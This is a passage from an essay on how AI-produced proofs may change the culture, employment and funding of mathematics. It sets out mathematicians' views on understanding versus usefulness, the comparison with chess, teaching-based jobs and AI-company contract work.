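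Bessis takes this view from William Thurston, a Fields Medalist, who argued in 1994 that mathematicians produce human understanding. Bessis admits that it can sound like an excuse from people who are losing, but Thurston made the argument long before machines seemed likely to take over mathematicians' other work.

The number theorist Michael Harris holds a similar view and is more suspicious of the companies involved. In an essay for Boston Review in June 2026, he describes mathematics as a gift economy, in which ideas count only if everyone can share them. He doubts that even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have much commercial value, because computers have already confirmed the hypothesis well enough for any practical purpose. He thinks AI companies pursue such proofs for prestige, which helps them attract investment.

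Matt Baker, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, also thinks the main purpose of mathematics is human understanding, but he considers AI a very good tool for it. He wrote *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* just after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He was excited by the tools but also mourned the culture they threatened. His colleague Josephine Yu told him that mathematics made by AI does not give her the same awe or joy. She compared it to a favourite band releasing an album of AI-generated songs, which she would not buy, though she understood many people would.

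Two others give more weight to usefulness. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at Harvard and OpenAI, considers a proposal that mathematics departments reserve jobs for people who avoid AI and give more credit to papers written without it. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, he replies that anyone who cares about applications cannot ignore discoveries just because a machine helped make them. He doesn't believe an academic field could survive on those terms. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an American institute for computer-aided mathematics, agrees that understanding matters but thinks mathematicians also owe their standing to the help they give other fields. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), he argues that mathematics will lose much of its legitimacy if scientists and engineers turn to AI for that help. He wants mathematicians to develop new uses of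 AI instead of looking for work it leaves them.

These views differ less on the value of understanding than on whether that value alone can support intellectual work. The difference mattered in a dispute in early 2026. Volunteers had spent nearly two years translating Maryna Viazovska's result on packing spheres in eight dimensions into a language that a computer can check. Then the company Math Inc. used AI to finish the work. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), Avigad writes that the finished translation was "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody had doubted the theorem. The volunteers had wanted to understand the theorem better and build tools for later work.

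Bessis fears that nobody will tidy up the company's 200,000 lines of code, because the credit for being first is gone. Avigad is more hopeful, because the company has agreed to help improve the code. Either way, the volunteers lost some of the reward for their work when a machine produced the part that could be counted, although the part they valued still had to be done.

### Critics and concert pianists

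Two forecasts in Quanta Magazine describe what mathematicians might do once machines prove the theorems. Mark Kisin of Harvard expects the field to become more like the humanities in the next 10 to 100 years. English departments mostly employ people who study literature rather than write it, and mathematicians might likewise analyse AI's proofs and teach them in seminars. Ronen Eldan, a researcher at OpenAI, passed on another mathematician's forecast that mathematicians would be like today's pianists, who mostly play other people's compositions but still draw an audience.

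Both comparisons describe a respected activity, but they imply different numbers of jobs for mathematicians. Universities employ literary critics because students take their courses, so under Kisin's comparison mathematicians' jobs would depend on enrolment. American English departments have been losing students for years, even though Shakespeare's reputation has not suffered. Concert pianists depend on ticket sales, and a few stars can satisfy most of the demand. Mathematicians would also have to find an audience, because at present mostly other mathematicians enjoy watching a proof.

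Chess is the most common comparison, and mathematicians disagree about how reassuring it is. Windows on Theory points out that chess is thriving decades after computers surpassed people at it, and Baker expects people to keep doing mathematics for the same reason they still play chess. Avigad finds this "small comfort", because schools do not require children to study chess for 13 years and few people can make a living by teaching it. These views can all be right, because chess has gained in popularity, which is evidence of cultural value, but supports far fewer professionals than mathematics does now.

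Bessis rejects the comparison for another reason. People can safely ignore chess if they don't enjoy it, he argues, but they understand the world better if they know some statistics or calculus. This is a good argument for teaching a great deal of mathematics but a weaker one for research, since a teacher can explain calculus well without having proved anything new.

### Who would pay

A collector who supported a painter by buying a picture became its sole owner. He could hang it, lend it to a museum or sell it at a profit, and dealers earned their living by finding such buyers. Nobody can own a theorem in this way, so someone who pays for a proof gets the same theorem as everyone else, along with some gratitude and perhaps prestige.

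Rulers sometimes supported scientists for the prestige. Windows on Theory lists several early scientists who had patrons, such as al-Khwarizmi, supported by the Abbasid caliphs, and Galileo, supported by the Medici. Others earned their living from different work, Fermat in the law and Newton at the Royal Mint. States began paying scientists for pure research only from the seventeenth century onwards, through royal academies and research universities. For two thousand years before that, mathematics had enormous cultural value but provided a living for very few people.

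Most mathematicians' jobs today depend on teaching. According to Avigad, universities employ mathematicians partly because some students want a mathematics degree, but more because future engineers, economists and computer scientists have to take mathematics courses. Suppose a university has 30 mathematicians and can afford 20 of them only because of these courses. If the other departments drop half the courses because their students use AI instead, ten posts lose their funding. The remaining 20 mathematicians might do work as admired as before, so a visitor to their seminar might not notice the loss.

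Avigad expects demand for these courses to fall slowly at first. He thinks enjoyment would be a weak argument for replacing the lost money, since music and art struggle for support even though people enjoy them greatly. The same difficulty applies to Sarah Hart's hope that mathematics will survive as painting did.

Research grants depend more directly on results. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that institutions fund mathematics as if theorems were its product, and that mathematicians use teaching to justify the expense. He believes the real product is understanding, which has never had a price. In August 2026, OpenAI reported solving ten long-open problems for about $2,000 of computing each, not counting failed attempts or the cost of developing the model. A funding agency that wants only theorems could reasonably ask why it should pay a researcher's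 salary for several years to get one.

Supporters of public funding reply that governments already pay for museums and orchestras that could not survive on ticket sales, and can also decide that a society needs people who understand mathematics. Barak argues that such people will matter even more if AI becomes powerful, because people need education to keep control of their own future. He also defends research driven by curiosity. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, but number theory later became the basis of much modern cryptography.

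The argument from education is the stronger of the two. People pay for teaching because they want to be able to do something themselves, so a machine that does it for them is only a partial substitute. Amit Zoran of the Hebrew University says in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study says AI is not killing art* that learning to paint used to change how a person saw the world, and that AI now lets people have the picture without that change. Anyone who wants the change still has to practise, probably with a teacher. But AI can also teach. Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard whom Bessis quotes, says that far fewer students now come to his office hours or ask for tutoring.

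Hardy's example supports research into questions with no obvious use, but not necessarily research by people. If AI can explore such questions more cheaply, a government could pay for that instead. Barak answers that useful results often take decades to appear, so it would be a long time before anyone could tell whether machines were successfully replacing human curiosity. That is a good reason to keep many mathematicians at work for now, although it doesn't establish how many.

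AI companies have become another source of income. Collas reports that they found published mathematics insufficient for training their models and had to commission new material from mathematicians. In January 2026, Handshake AI offered members of Harris's department $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model. Harris regards this as alienated labour, since the company owns the results. The work may also disappear once training no longer requires it.

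It is uncertain how the losses would be distributed. Swaminathan doubts that research mathematics will last as a profession outside the most elite institutions. A mathematics professor who commented on Bessis's essay thought that the elite had more reason to worry, because people at ordinary universities had always seen teaching as an essential part of their job. The elite may feel the greater loss of purpose, but a rich university can keep paying for research that its students don't need, while a poorer one has to match its spending to its enrolments.

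Public support was already shrinking for other reasons. Boston Review reports that the United States lost 200 mathematics PhD places this year to cuts in graduate programmes. Harris estimates that the market value of the ventures working on AI for mathematics would pay for 200 places a year for the next 500 years.
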